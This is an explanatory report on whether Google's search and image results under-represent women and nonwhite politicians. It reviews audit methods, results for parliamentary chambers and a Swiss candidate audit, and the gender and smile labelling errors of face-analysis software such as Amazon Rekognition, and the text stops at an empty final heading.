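# Gender and Racial Bias in Search Results About Politicians: Algorithm or Underlying Web?

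## How does a search engine choose what to show about a politician, and what counts as bias?

Search engines are one of the main ways people look for information about politics. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have examined what Google and its competitors return for searches about politicians, candidates and parliaments, and whether the results differ between women and men or between white and nonwhite politicians. Most of this work is about gender, and most of it is about Google, which received nearly 90 per cent of US searches in 2020.

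Political representation is itself unequal. Women held 26.7 per cent of parliamentary seats worldwide in 2024, according to figures collected by Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*. In the US House of Representatives elected in 2022, 29 per cent of members were women and 26 per cent were nonwhite, compared with 50.5 per cent and 41.1 per cent of the general population. Political scientists call a group's share of a political body's members its descriptive representation. By analogy, its share of the people who appear in search results is its algorithmic representation.

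Whether a search engine is responsible for a gap between groups depends on how it produces its results. Two searches illustrate the process. In one, a Swiss voter types the first and last name of a candidate in the 2023 federal elections. In the other, someone in the United States types "senate person" into Google's image search. Rohrbach and colleagues added "person" in their parliament study so that the results would show people and not buildings.

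### From the web to the results page

In its guide for website owners, Google divides search into crawling, indexing and serving. Most of the work for both searches happens before anyone enters a query.

Google collects web pages, or crawls them, with a program called Googlebot. The web has no central register, so Googlebot finds pages by revisiting known ones, following links and reading lists that site owners submit. It does not fetch every page it finds, because some owners block it and some pages require a login. The pages about a little-known Swiss candidate might be a party profile, a personal website, an official candidate list and two or three local newspaper articles, so missing even one changes what Google can show about the candidate. Googlebot has far more material on the US Senate.

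During indexing, Google's software analyses the text, titles and images of each page and stores the results in a database called the index. It also groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative page of each group, which may then appear in search results. If ten newspapers print the same agency report about a candidate, Google may treat the ten copies as one page. Google does not guarantee that it will index a page, and it lists low-quality content among the reasons for leaving one out. The search engine therefore chooses from a set of pages that is smaller than the web and has a different mix of content.

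Serving begins when the user presses enter, and it combines matching, ranking and display. According to Google's *How results are automatically generated*, the most basic sign that a page is relevant is that it contains the words of the query. This constrains a name search fairly tightly, since the pages have to mention that person. A search for "Senate person" gives the ranking system much more room to affect who appears, because thousands of photographs of senators, witnesses, staff and protesters could match it.

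Ranking puts the matching pages in order. Google says that relevance depends on hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location, language and device. Location matters in a search for "senate", for example, because the word refers to one chamber in Washington and another in Canberra. Google also says that a page's political leanings do not influence its ranking, but this statement does not cover the gender or race of the people on the page.

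Ranking also depends on what earlier users did. In its remedies ruling in the antitrust case against Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that the company uses data about users at every step of the process, including to decide which sites to crawl and how often. NavBoost, one of Google's core ranking models, runs on 13 months of clicks and queries. An internal Google document quoted in the ruling describes each search as giving Google feedback of the form "this search result is better than that one".

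Google has far more of this feedback for a well-known senator's name than for a minor candidate's. Engineers call rare queries "long-tail" queries, and they make up about a third of all searches and 90 per cent of all distinct ones, according to a Google document in the court record. A minor candidate's name is probably one of these. Google has seen few people search for it and few clicks on the results, so it has little direct evidence of what users prefer.

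Finally, the engine lays out the page. The mix of text links, pictures and local results changes with the query, and order matters because users click far more often on links near the top. In *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, a study of Swiss candidates, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025) therefore treat the engine as a gatekeeper that has influence in two ways, by including more results from a given type of source, such as news media, and by placing those results higher.

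### Pictures and search suggestions

Image search follows the same stages, but a photograph contains no words to match against a query, so Google works out what it shows largely from the page around it. Google's advice to site owners mentions captions, image titles and the file name, which gives "very light clues", and emphasises alt text, a written description for people who cannot see the image. Google combines this text with computer vision, software that analyses the picture itself. In their parliament study, Rohrbach and colleagues describe most search engines as evaluating only the surrounding text. On either account, search engines rely heavily on the text. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Describes Importance Of Page Image Is Embedded On For SEO* quotes a Google representative on how a photograph of a beach could be a relaxing poster, a hotel's advertisement or the site of a chemical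 spill, depending on the context.

Captions and page titles therefore help determine which politicians count as a "senate person". If newspapers captioned pictures of male senators with their office and pictures of female senators with only their names, a search for the senate would favour the men, even if the papers printed equal numbers of photographs of each and the ranking formula did not use gender.

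Search suggestions, the phrases that appear while a user is typing, come from a separate system. According to Google, they reflect past searches, adjusted for language, location, rising interest in a topic and the user's own history. Some individual words and phrases are also based on patterns in text across the web. Google warns against reading the list as a simple ranking of the most common queries.

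Google also filters the list. It does not allow suggestions that attach disparaging or sensitive terms to a named individual, or that amount to a position for or against a political figure. It has had a policy on names since 2016, and it admits that its caution about names may also block some harmless suggestions. A researcher who types a politician's name therefore sees what people searched for, minus what Google removed. A difference between the suggestions for women and men could come from the searches or from the filter, and a lack of difference could mean that the filter removed one that existed in the searches. These rules apply only to suggestions, not to search results.

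### Three explanations for a gap

Differences between groups can arise at several points in this process. Voters and parties determine who holds office. Journalists, campaign staff and Wikipedia editors determine what appears online about those people and how it is worded. The search engine indexes some of that material and ranks it. Users choose which queries to type and which results to click. Researchers have therefore offered three kinds of explanation for unequal results.

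Source skew is a difference already present in the material the engine can choose from. If four in five news photographs from a parliament show men, a search engine that picked among them at random would also show mostly men. The unequal distribution of seats affects results mainly in this way, because groups with fewer seats appear in fewer photographs of politicians in office.

Ranking skew is a difference the engine adds when it selects and orders material. It can arise without a rule that mentions gender or race. For example, an engine that favours large news organisations would produce this skew if those organisations covered men more than smaller outlets did.

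User-driven skew comes from what people type and click. The wording of a query can be enough to cause it. In many languages, a word such as "politician" has a masculine and a feminine form, and Rohrbach and colleagues avoided such words in their parliament queries because the choice of form would probably change the results. Clicks can also cause it, because a system that learns from them may move the familiar male face up the page if users pick it more often.

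The three are hard to separate in practice. Users can click only on results the engine shows them, so the clicks that shape future rankings partly reflect current ones. The court's finding about crawling means that user behaviour also affects which pages are in the index. Rohrbach and colleagues describe a longer feedback loop, in which results that show few women lower people's sense of women's electoral chances, which may discourage women from running and so leave fewer of them in future results. A single snapshot of search results reflects all these effects combined.

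### Bias and the benchmark

The standard definition of bias in this field comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper on bias in computer systems. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) restates this definition, calling a system biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. Under the original definition, a systematic error with no unfair outcome is not bias, and neither is a one-off injustice. Researchers who audit political searches have kept mainly the requirement that bias be systematic. Rohrbach and colleagues define bias as performance that is systematically skewed towards particular individuals or groups, and they use the term for skew against a group too. Researchers can measure this kind of bias without first settling what is fair.

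Friedman and colleagues also sort bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society and its institutions, technical bias from design decisions, and emergent bias from people using the finished system. These categories correspond only roughly to source, ranking and user-driven skew. For example, a designer's own prejudice counts as preexisting bias but would appear in a search engine's ranking.

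Whether search results are skewed depends on the benchmark, the figure against which a researcher compares them. Imagine an image search for the US House of Representatives that returns pictures of 100 people, 29 of them women. The results fall 21 percentage points short of equal numbers of women and men, but they match women's 29 per cent share of the seats. Now suppose that women made up 35 per cent of the people in all the relevant photographs on the web. The results would then fall six points short of women's share of the material available to the engine, which would suggest that the engine's selection had lowered that share, even though the results match the chamber.

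The same applies to race. If 26 of the 100 people were nonwhite, the page would match the House but be 15 percentage points below the nonwhite share of the population.

Rohrbach and colleagues call a shortfall against equal numbers absolute underrepresentation and a shortfall against the share of seats relative underrepresentation. In their account, a results page can fall short of parity simply by portraying a male-dominated parliament accurately, and the objection is then that search engines help keep politics looking like a male domain. A page that shows a smaller share of women than the parliament has is also inaccurate. Which standard a search engine should meet is a question of values that measurement can't settle, but researchers can measure how far the results are from each benchmark, provided they name the benchmark.

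A single candidate has no share of seats to match, so for name searches researchers compare the results for women with the results for men. For instance, they check whether the same proportion of links lead to news coverage. In their Swiss study, Rohrbach and colleagues also compared women's presence in the image results with women's share of places on the electoral lists.

### How an audit works

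Outsiders cannot inspect Google's ranking code, so researchers use algorithm audits, in which they send controlled queries to a system and analyse the results. This is difficult because two people who type the same words may see different results for reasons unrelated to the politician, such as where they are, when they search or what they searched for last week.

Many search audits use virtual agents, scripts that imitate a person at a browser. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) describes one such system. Each agent opens a search engine's home page, enters a query, scrolls through the results as a person would, and sends a copy of every page to a server. After each query it clears the browser's data, including cookies, so that earlier searches cannot affect later ones. Because results can change during the day, all the agents start at the same minute and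 begin a new round every seven minutes.

Researchers can collect results in other ways, but each has a drawback. Some companies offer programmers a direct data connection, which is simpler to use but sometimes returns different results from the ordinary web page. Researchers can also record real behaviour by recruiting volunteers to install tracking software, but they cannot make hundreds of people search from the same place at the same moment.

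Location changes search results even for anonymous users. Ulloa and colleagues cite an earlier audit of Google that varied age, gender, browsing history and location, and found that only browsing history and location significantly personalised the results. The Swiss study therefore used 240 agents that all had internet addresses in Zürich and used the Swiss version of Google. They searched for the names of all 5,883 candidates on 1 October 2023 and again on 17 October, shortly before the vote.

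Even with these precautions, agents with identical settings that search at the same moment can receive different results, so a single search is weak evidence. Rohrbach and colleagues ran their first parliament audit with one agent, then repeated it with 20 agents searching at once from each of 11 locations for 20 legislative chambers, a total of 4,400 queries. They found substantial random variation. Repeating searches allows researchers to average over this variation and distinguish chance differences from the systematic skew that the definition of bias requires.

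A clean browser shows what a person with no search history would see. This makes results comparable, but other users' clicks have still shaped the ranking. Researchers also write the queries themselves. Voters do search for candidates by name, but they probably don't type "senate person". Rohrbach and colleagues call their own queries somewhat artificial and suggest that future audits begin by collecting the searches people really make.

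## Do image searches for parliaments show fewer women than actually sit in them?

On average, image searches for parliaments underrepresent women only slightly, if at all. When Rohrbach and colleagues searched Google Images for 84 parliamentary chambers in August 2023, women made up just under 30 per cent of the people pictured, close to their share of seats. Individual chambers varied widely around that average. When the researchers repeated the searches for 20 chambers in March 2024, women's share in searches for lower chambers was smaller.

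### How the audits counted women

In the 2023 audit, a script ran the searches through a VPN, a service that gives a computer an internet address in another country. Rohrbach and colleagues planned to cover 70 countries, but problems with the VPN reduced that to 56. In each country the script searched google.com for the name of the chamber in the country's main language, followed by the word for "person", such as "senado persona" in Spain or "riigikogu isik" in Estonia. For countries with two chambers, it ran one query for each. It saved roughly the first 75 images from every query, which gave 6,363 images showing 58,343 people.

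The psychologists Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio searched Google Images for "person" in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022). The word has the same form for women and men, even in gendered languages such as Spanish. Rohrbach and colleagues later used the same word and its translations.

Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis program, then found the faces in each image and labelled each one male or female from its appearance. Such programs make more mistakes with some groups than with others, but on a sample of 300 the labels closely matched the researchers' own (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

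The main measure is the share of women in each image, averaged over the images that contain at least one detectable face. A photograph of two women and two men scores 50 per cent, and a portrait of one man scores zero. Every image has the same weight, so the portrait counts as much as a wide shot of 200 members. In 2023, about a third of the lower-chamber images and a quarter of the upper-chamber ones had no detectable face, so adding "person" to the query only partly solved the problem of empty buildings.

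The 2024 audit covered fewer parliaments but ran far more searches, using 20 virtual agents in each of 11 countries. Rohrbach and colleagues saved up to 50 images from each search, collecting 152,098 images that show 1.3 million people. Many are repeats, because all 220 agents sent every query. The extra searches measure how much Google's results fluctuate but add little information about parliaments.

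### The averages

| Audit and type of chamber | Women among people shown | Confidence interval | Women's share of seats in the countries searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, lower or single | 29.2% | 26.8–31.7% | about 31% |
| August 2023, upper | 28.1% | 26.3–31.4% | about 30% |
| March 2024, lower or single | 22.5% | 18.2–26.9% | about 29% |
| March 2024, upper | 27.0% | 22.3–31.8% | about 32% |

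Rohrbach and colleagues note that the 2023 search results show a slightly higher share of women than the 26.7 per cent of parliamentary seats that women held worldwide. The exact date of that benchmark hardly matters, because the world figure changes slowly. The Inter-Parliamentary Union put it at 26.5 per cent in January 2023 and 26.9 per cent a year later, and its *Women in parliament in 2025* gives 27.5 per cent for January 2026.

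The choice of countries matters more. The 2023 audit covered most of Europe and much of Latin America but only one country in sub-Saharan Africa, and the countries it covered elect more women than the world average. The last column of the table is a simple average of women's seat shares in those countries in September 2022. It is a rough benchmark because later elections moved some of the shares by several points. Women's share of the 2023 results is about two points below this benchmark, whereas it was one to three points above the world figure. The two-point gap is within the margin of error, so the 2023 results still roughly match the seats.

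In the 2024 image results, women made up 22.5 per cent of the people shown for lower chambers, about six points less than their average share of seats in the 11 countries covered. The confidence interval lies entirely below that share. For upper chambers, the gap was about five points.

Part of the lower-chamber gap comes from how the measure weights images. The average lower-chamber image in 2024 showed 3.1 women and 8.2 men, so women were about 27 per cent of all faces. The main measure averages the share of women in each image, so a portrait counts as much as a crowd scene. This gives a lower figure because women were scarcer in portraits and small groups than in crowd scenes. Either method is defensible, but someone glancing down a results page probably notices pictures more than individual faces in a crowd, which favours the lower figure.

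### Individual chambers

In 2023, Google's results showed significantly fewer women than the chamber contained in 20 of the 84 cases and significantly more in 21. In the other 43, including the US House of Representatives, the difference was not statistically significant. If Google's results had matched every chamber, chance alone would have produced about four significant differences at the usual threshold, so most of the 41 found are probably real differences between the pictures Google returned that day and the chamber's membership. They cancel out in the average because about half go in each direction.

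A difference found on one day may not last, however. In the 2023 audit, women's share of the people shown for the US Senate was 5.8 points below their share of seats, but this was barely significant, with a confidence interval from 11.6 to 0.07 points below. In the 2024 audit, Rohrbach and colleagues found that women's share in searches for the US Senate ranged from roughly 10 per cent to about half, depending on the agent and its location. The middle of that range was slightly above women's actual share. The 2023 audit sent each query once, so its confidence intervals don't include this variation between searches, and some of the 41 differences might have disappeared on a second attempt.

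Other gaps were stable. For Japan and Brazil, every search in 2024 returned a larger share of women than the chamber had.

Language and location also affected the results. In the 2023 audit, the researchers repeated 17 queries in a minority language, such as Spanish in the United States or French in Canada. The share of women was about four points higher in the main language. In 2024, agents in Canada and Australia ran the same queries for upper chambers, but women made up 20.0 per cent of the results in Canada and 29.1 per cent in Australia. Searching from the country whose parliament was being searched for raised the share of women by just under two points.

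### Chambers with few women and chambers with many

Women make up only about 10 per cent of the lower house in Japan and 18 per cent in Brazil. Both countries fit a general pattern in the data. Image searches return more women for chambers with more women, but the share of women varies less across the results than across the chambers.

In the 2024 audit, each additional percentage point of women in a chamber was associated with a 0.50-point higher share of women in the images (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.53). If one chamber is 20 per cent women and another is 30 per cent, the images for the second should therefore contain about five percentage points more women. In the 2023 audit, the figure was only about 0.2 points, so the same ten-point difference between chambers corresponded to a difference of about two points in the images.

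If women's share of the images rose by one percentage point for each one-point rise in their share of seats, the slope would be 1. With a smaller slope, image shares vary less than seat shares. The table below shows what this implies for lower chambers. The figures are rough because each column is calculated from a straight line with that audit's slope, drawn through its average result.

| Women in the chamber | Women in the images, 2023 slope | Women in the images, 2024 slope |
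|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 13% |
| 30% | 29% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |

On either line, a parliament with equal numbers of women and men would appear in the search results as one-third women, 17 points short. For a parliament that is 10 per cent women, the results would overstate women's share by three points on the 2024 line and 15 on the 2023 line. The average search result can therefore match the average parliament even if there are large errors for parliaments with few or many women. If these lines are right, image searches understate women's share most in the countries that have elected the highest shares of women.

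The slope of 0.50 is less certain than its narrow interval makes it look. The interval is narrow because the model uses more than 115,000 images, but those images come from only 20 queries. Rohrbach and colleagues report a simple correlation of 0.33 across the 20 chambers, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), possibly because there were so few chambers.

The model also gives each country its own baseline. With thousands of images for every chamber, the slope therefore comes almost entirely from differences between chambers within the nine countries that have two. It is better evidence about how Australia's House compares with its Senate than about how Japan compares with South Africa.

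The 2023 audit is the stronger of the two for comparing countries. The correlation between women's share of seats and their share of images was 0.38 for lower chambers and 0.57 for upper chambers, both statistically significant. But a correlation of 0.38 means that women's share of lower-chamber seats accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation between countries in their share of Google's image results.

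### Who else is in the pictures

Many of the people in these images may be former members, staff or visitors. The researchers used Rekognition to label the gender of each face but did not identify the people, so their data do not show how many were sitting members.

This could explain the compression without any preference on Google's part. Suppose half the faces in the results belong to sitting members, picked at random, and the other half to a mix of people, 30 per cent of them women in every country. The results would then show 20 per cent women for a chamber with 10 per cent women, and 40 per cent for a chamber with 50 per cent. The slope would be 0.5, even though the selection of members was fair.

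Google's buttons for narrowing search results give some hints about what this mixture contains. Rohrbach and colleagues included them in the mock results pages they built for later experiments, which copied the layout of real Google searches. For the US House, the buttons included "house speaker" and "kevin mccarthy", the Speaker at the time. For the British House of Commons, they included "18th century", "middle ages" and "canadian". Historical pictures of the Commons would lower the share of women, because no woman sat there before the 20th century.

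Prominent members may also be over-represented in the results. IPU (2024) found that women made up 23.8 per cent of the world's Speakers of parliament, about three points below their share of members. Over-representing leaders would therefore lower women's share of the results only slightly on average, but in a single country it could raise or lower that share substantially, depending on who is Speaker.

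A more serious problem is that countries share names for their chambers. The researchers' list of search terms has "senate person" for Australia, Canada and the United States. In the 2024 audit, an agent in Tokyo sent the same words for all three countries, and the researchers compared the results with three different senates. In September 2022 women held about 57 per cent of the seats in Australia's Senate, 49 per cent in Canada's and 25 per cent in the US Senate, so no set of pictures could match all three. This lowers the slope, and it may be why results varied more for English-speaking countries than for most others. The same problem arises in German, where "Bundesrat" means the upper chamber in Germany and Austria but the seven-member national government in Switzerland.

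The word "person" may also skew the results. *Representativeness and face-ism*, an audit of Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex, found that searches for "person" returned fewer images of women than of men, most clearly on Bing and Yandex. Vlasceanu and Amodio found that the same search on Google returned about 90 per cent men in Hungary and Turkey but about 70 per cent women in Belgium. If some of the pictures for "senate person" match mainly the second word, part of the difference between countries does not come from their parliaments. Searching for "person" alone in the same countries on the same day would have made it possible to estimate the size of that part.

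### Different conclusions in the preprint and the article

The preprint *Finding the white male* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2024), released in May 2024 before peer review, was harsher on search engines than the published article. It reported that its audits showed how search engines "reflect and uphold structural inequalities" by under-representing and misrepresenting women and nonwhite politicians. Two years later, in the published article, Rohrbach and colleagues concluded that women's share of the images "on average accurately mirrors the actual gender composition of legislative bodies", though that share was below half.

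Both versions report two audits of image searches and two online experiments. The article's audit figures can support either conclusion, depending on the benchmark.

The average share of women in the image results is 21 to 28 percentage points below 50 per cent throughout both audits. That gap is too large for any plausible measurement error to close, so Google's results under-represent women relative to equal numbers of women and men. However, the 2023 figure for lower chambers is 2.5 points above women's actual share of seats worldwide, which is 26.7 per cent, so the results do not under-represent women by that benchmark.

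The argument for showing equal numbers of women and men is that even an accurate picture of a male-dominated parliament can make politics look like a job for men. But equal numbers would mislead people about who makes their laws, and might leave them thinking that women already had equal representation. Rohrbach and colleagues leave open whether people should expect search engines to correct a real imbalance or reproduce it.

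The article's version is the better guide to whether Google makes things worse. Its authors had expected the results to show fewer women than sit in parliament, but reported that the evidence was mixed. But "roughly, on average" would describe the findings better than "accurately", because women's share of the results differed significantly from their share of seats in 41 of 84 chambers, and the 2024 averages were five or six points below women's seat shares in the countries searched. The audits found nothing as lopsided as the pages in the authors' experiments, which showed one woman for every nine men.

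### Why the correlation does not identify a cause

The method of comparing countries also comes from Vlasceanu and Amodio. In August 2021, a research assistant who did not know what the researchers hoped to find tried to connect by VPN to 153 countries and succeeded for 37. For each, the assistant searched Google Images for "person" in the local language and counted the women and men in the first 100 results. A second assistant repeated the procedure in November and reached 52 countries.

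Vlasceanu and Amodio compared these counts with the Global Gender Gap Index, a World Economic Forum score that combines gender gaps in the economy, education, health and politics. Countries with more gender inequality had more men in their search results, with a correlation of 0.47 in August and 0.50 in November. For the 30 countries that appeared in both rounds, the August and November figures had a correlation of 0.60, so a country's ranking could change considerably in three months.

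Vlasceanu and Amodio took this as evidence that search algorithms reproduce the inequality of the society around them. This correlation and the one between parliaments and their images both support that as a description, but neither shows where in the process the inequality enters. Source skew, ranking skew and user-driven skew would all produce the same pattern.

Newspaper photographs and users' clicks could both favour men more strongly in countries where men hold more of the seats. A skewed ranking formula can also produce a correlation between women's share of seats and their share of images. If an engine halved women's share everywhere, chambers with 20, 30 and 40 per cent women would produce images with 10, 15 and 20 per cent, and the correlation would be perfect.

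Countries are also less independent of one another than the statistics assume. The search terms for Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Spain all include the phrase "senado persona", and Google can draw results for all five from the same Spanish-language pages. Counting them as five separate observations overstates the amount of evidence.

Even if image results matched the makeup of a parliament, the ranking system could still be biased against women, because women's share of the available photographs may be higher than their share of the seats. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that search engines add no gender bias to the existing inequality in politics. To support that, they would need to know women's share of the photographs Google could choose from for each chamber, which they did not measure.

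## What do image searches for individual politicians show?

Google's image results for individual politicians differ slightly between women and men. The best evidence comes from Switzerland, where Rohrbach and colleagues searched for every candidate in the 2023 federal elections. Women made up a slightly smaller share of the people pictured than of the candidates, and they smiled slightly more often than men. Both differences are small enough that errors by the image-analysis software could explain much of them.

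Searching for a politician by name avoids some of the problems with queries such as "senate person", because each search has one intended subject and official election data list that person's gender.

### The Swiss audit

The researchers took the candidates' names from the website of the Federal Statistical Office. They hosted the audit's 240 agents on 120 virtual machines, which are simulated computers in a data centre. They ran the first wave of searches three weeks before the election and the second about one week before.

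The agents collected 1.8 million image results in the first wave and 3.6 million in the second, or 308 and 619 per candidate. These totals include duplicates, which the researchers removed before the analysis. They then averaged the images for each candidate, so each wave has 5,883 observations. The audit also collected text results and compared both kinds of result with the votes that candidates received.

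Amazon Rekognition, the program from the parliament audits, labelled the people in the pictures. From its labels the researchers calculated four figures for each candidate:

- the share of women among the people shown;
- the average probability that the most prominent face in a picture is smiling;
- "positive affect", the combined probability that the face looks happy or calm;
- "negative affect", the combined probability that it looks afraid, angry, sad or disgusted.

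When they compared women with men, they adjusted for party, canton, position on the electoral list and whether the candidate already sat in parliament.

### How many women appear

Women made up 38.7 per cent of the people shown in Google's results in the first wave and 39.1 per cent in the second, compared with 42.5 per cent of the candidates on the lists. This gap of three to four percentage points was statistically significant in both waves, but Rohrbach and colleagues call it rather small.

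If Google had returned only portraits of the right candidates, exactly 42.5 per cent of the people pictured would have been women. The shortfall therefore comes from other people in the pictures, unless the software miscounted. There were many of these people. Portraits alone would have made the share of women 100 points higher in searches for women than in searches for men. The actual difference was only 13.6 points, which works out at roughly 47 per cent women in searches for women and 33 per cent in searches for men. The other people were probably running mates in group photographs, colleagues, and strangers with the same name.

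Searches for male politicians showed about one more man than woman (0.98 in the first wave and 0.94 in the second). Searches for female politicians showed about 0.1 more men than women, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study reports these figures per query, but they are probably averages per image, because one extra man on a whole page of results would leave the page almost half women, not one-third.

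Rohrbach and colleagues conclude that men are visible by default, while women reach similar numbers only when users search for them specifically. A simpler reading of the same figures is that the other people pictured are mostly men, whoever the user searches for, and the candidate's own face accounts for most of the difference when she is a woman. By a rough calculation from the 13.6-point gap, about 38 per cent of those other people were women.

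Results also differed by party. Searches for candidates of the Swiss People's Party (SVP), the largest party and a right-wing conservative one, showed the smallest share of women. The share was four to seven percentage points higher for the other parties, even after adjusting for the candidate's gender. The SVP also has few women in office, at 19.4 per cent of its elected members of the National Council, the lower house, compared with 58.5 per cent for the Social Democrats. Electoral lists with more women tended to have more women in the pictures, but the correlation was only 0.12, equivalent to about 1 per cent of the variation. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest the link arises because parties produce much of their campaign material for a whole list, so women who run together appear together online.

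### Smiles and emotions

The average smiling score was 65.3 per cent for women and 60.9 per cent for men, or about 13 smiling pictures in 20 for women and 12 in 20 for men. Adjusting for party, canton and the other factors widened the gap from 4.4 to 5.4 percentage points.

| First wave | Women compared with men (adjusted) | 95% confidence interval | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
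| Smiling | +5.4 points | +4.5 to +6.4 | 0.29 |
| Happy or calm | +1.8 points | +1.0 to +2.6 | 0.12 |
| Afraid, angry, sad or disgusted | −1.1 points | −1.4 to −0.7 | 0.16 |

The last column compares each gap with the standard deviation, a measure of how much candidates differ from one another. Researchers often call a gap of 0.2 standard deviations small. On the unadjusted smiling scores, a randomly chosen woman would score higher than a randomly chosen man about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Few people who looked up two candidates would notice this difference.

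All three gaps are highly significant (p < 0.001), mainly because the audit covers about 2,500 women and 3,400 men, enough for even a one-point gap in smiling to be significant by the usual test. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but party and canton were associated with larger differences than gender was. Smiling scores were 7.8 points lower for Social Democrats than for SVP candidates, and cantons typically differed from the average by about 11 points. Gender, party, list position and incumbency together accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in smiling, and adding canton raised this to about 30 per cent.

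The difference in emotion between pictures of women and men depended on the party. Google's pictures of women from conservative parties showed more positive and less negative emotion than those of their male colleagues or of women from left-wing parties. For women from the Greens and the Social Democrats, negative emotion was as common as for men. Rohrbach and colleagues link this to research finding that gender stereotypes matter more in parties that champion traditional family roles. They also cite Jungblut and Haim's earlier study of Bing image searches for candidates in the 2019 European elections, which found more pleasant expressions in pictures of women and more anger in pictures of men.

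Most cantons showed no significant gender difference in emotion. Women's pictures showed both more positive and less negative emotion than men's only in Bern, Lucerne and Grisons, and no canton showed the reverse. A small difference throughout the country would also produce this pattern, because reliably detecting a gap of 0.15 standard deviations would take roughly 700 women and 700 men per canton, and the average canton had fewer than 300 candidates in total. However, Zürich, the most populous canton, is not one of the three, so the difference may also vary from place to place.

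### How the software labels a face

Rekognition first looks for faces in a picture. According to the *FaceDetail* documentation from Amazon Web Services (AWS), it can then return an estimated age range, a gender, whether the person is smiling and which emotions the face appears to express. It gives its judgements about smiling and emotion a confidence score between 0 and 100. These judgements are based only on appearance, and AWS warns that someone who looks sad may be pretending.

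The gender label has a similar limit. According to AWS's *Gender*, the software might, for example, label a male actor female if he is wearing a long-haired wig and earrings. AWS says the label suits statistics about groups, which is how the Swiss audit used it, but not decisions about a person's gender identity.

Programs of this kind learn from large collections of labelled photographs, so they also learn which things tend to appear together. If every man in the training pictures wore a suit and no woman did, the program could learn to miss a suit worn by a woman. Similarly, it can learn to miss men's smiles if the pictures contain more smiling women than smiling men.

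Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, tested for such errors using pictures of members of the US Congress who served from 2017 to 2019. They ran the official portraits and a sample of 9,250 images from members' Twitter accounts through Google Cloud Vision, a commercial tool that labels the contents of pictures. At least three paid workers looked at each Twitter image and recorded whether they saw men or women.

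Google's tool rarely gave false positives, but it often missed people in the images. It recognised the woman in 75.5 per cent of congresswomen's portraits and the man in 85.8 per cent of congressmen's. In the Twitter images, which are more varied, it found 25.8 per cent of the women and 45.3 per cent of the men the workers saw.

The tool's other labels also differed by gender. On average, a woman's portrait received 5.3 labels for physical traits, compared with 1.8 for a man's, while a man's received more labels for occupation (4.7 against 3). Most of the labels were accurate, and the bias came from which accurate labels the tool returned.

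The smile label is the most relevant to the Swiss results. Google's tool applied it to more than 90 per cent of the congresswomen and fewer than 25 per cent of the congressmen, a gap of more than 65 points. By the researchers' count, 91 per cent of the women and 86 per cent of the men were smiling, a gap of five points. That count was uncertain because many expressions were borderline. Amazon's and Microsoft's tools also applied the label to women much more often than to men. Schwemmer and colleagues recommend that researchers avoid it altogether.

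These results describe software from several years ago. Google removed the gender labels from its tool in 2020, and Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion detection by the end of June 2023, as Jisc's *Face Emotion Detection* notes. The Swiss audit ran about three months later and used Amazon's tool, which still offered both kinds of label. Schwemmer and colleagues also tested general picture labels, whereas the Swiss audit relied on Amazon's analysis of faces, so the error rates Schwemmer and colleagues found don't directly apply to the audit.

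Newer tests found that Amazon's gender labels were more accurate than before, but still not equally accurate for all groups. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), the software was right for 99.0 per cent of men and 95.4 per cent of women from the Global North, and for 98.5 per cent of men and 82.1 per cent of women from the Global South. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) compared faces classed as attractive and unattractive. Amazon's tool was the most robust of the three tested, but the precision of its "woman" label fell from 100 per cent for attractive women to 89 per cent for unattractive ones. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that Amazon's tool and a competitor labelled gender less accurately for people with Down syndrome than for a control group.

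### Could labelling errors explain the Swiss results?

In these tests, software mostly errs by counting too few women, which is also the direction of the Swiss result. If the software were right for 95.4 per cent of women and 99.0 per cent of men, a set of pictures with 42.5 per cent women would appear to have about 41.1 per cent. Mislabelling at that rate would explain 1.4 points of the 3.8-point gap in the first wave. If the software were right for only about 90 per cent of women, mislabelling would explain the whole gap.

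Missed faces could have the same effect. If Rekognition had overlooked women and men at the rates that Google's tool did in the congressional portraits, a set with 42.5 per cent women would have appeared to contain 39.4 per cent, close to what the Swiss audit found. There is no evidence that Rekognition missed faces at these rates. Rohrbach and colleagues found close agreement when they checked the gender labels by hand in 300 cases from the parliament images, but that check offers little reassurance about faces the software didn't detect.

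The smiling gap is more exposed to error. The researchers report no hand check of the smile or emotion labels, and a modest imbalance in the software's accuracy could produce the gap. If women and men each smiled in 62 per cent of their pictures, and the software recognised 97 per cent of women's smiles but 90 per cent of men's, it would report smiles in 60 per cent of women's pictures and 56 per cent of men's, almost exactly the gap that the audit found. An error in the other direction would hide a larger difference, but the congressional test gives no reason to expect one. Rekognition almost certainly erred less than Google's tool did, because an error that large would have produced a far larger gap.

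The emotion scores are also hard to reconcile with the smiling scores. A smiling face normally looks happy, so the score for happy or calm faces should be at least as high as the score for smiling faces, but it averaged 55.9 per cent, lower than the smiling scores of both women and men. This may be because pictures without a clear face entered the two averages differently. Calm also counts as positive, so a man with a neutral expression can receive the same score as a smiling woman, which may be why the gender gap is smaller in positive emotion than in smiling.

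The party pattern is harder to attribute to software error, because Rekognition receives only a photograph, not the candidate's party. An error that affected all women equally would raise scores equally for left-wing and conservative women. Conservative women might still differ in age, hair or make-up in ways that affect the software, and the researchers did not adjust for age. Even so, the party difference is better evidence of a real difference in the pictures than the overall gap between women and men. Researchers could check both differences by labelling several hundred of the Swiss images by hand.

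Even a real difference in smiling could come from the photographs that candidates choose to publish, and Google's ranking need not have contributed.

### A small study of Congress

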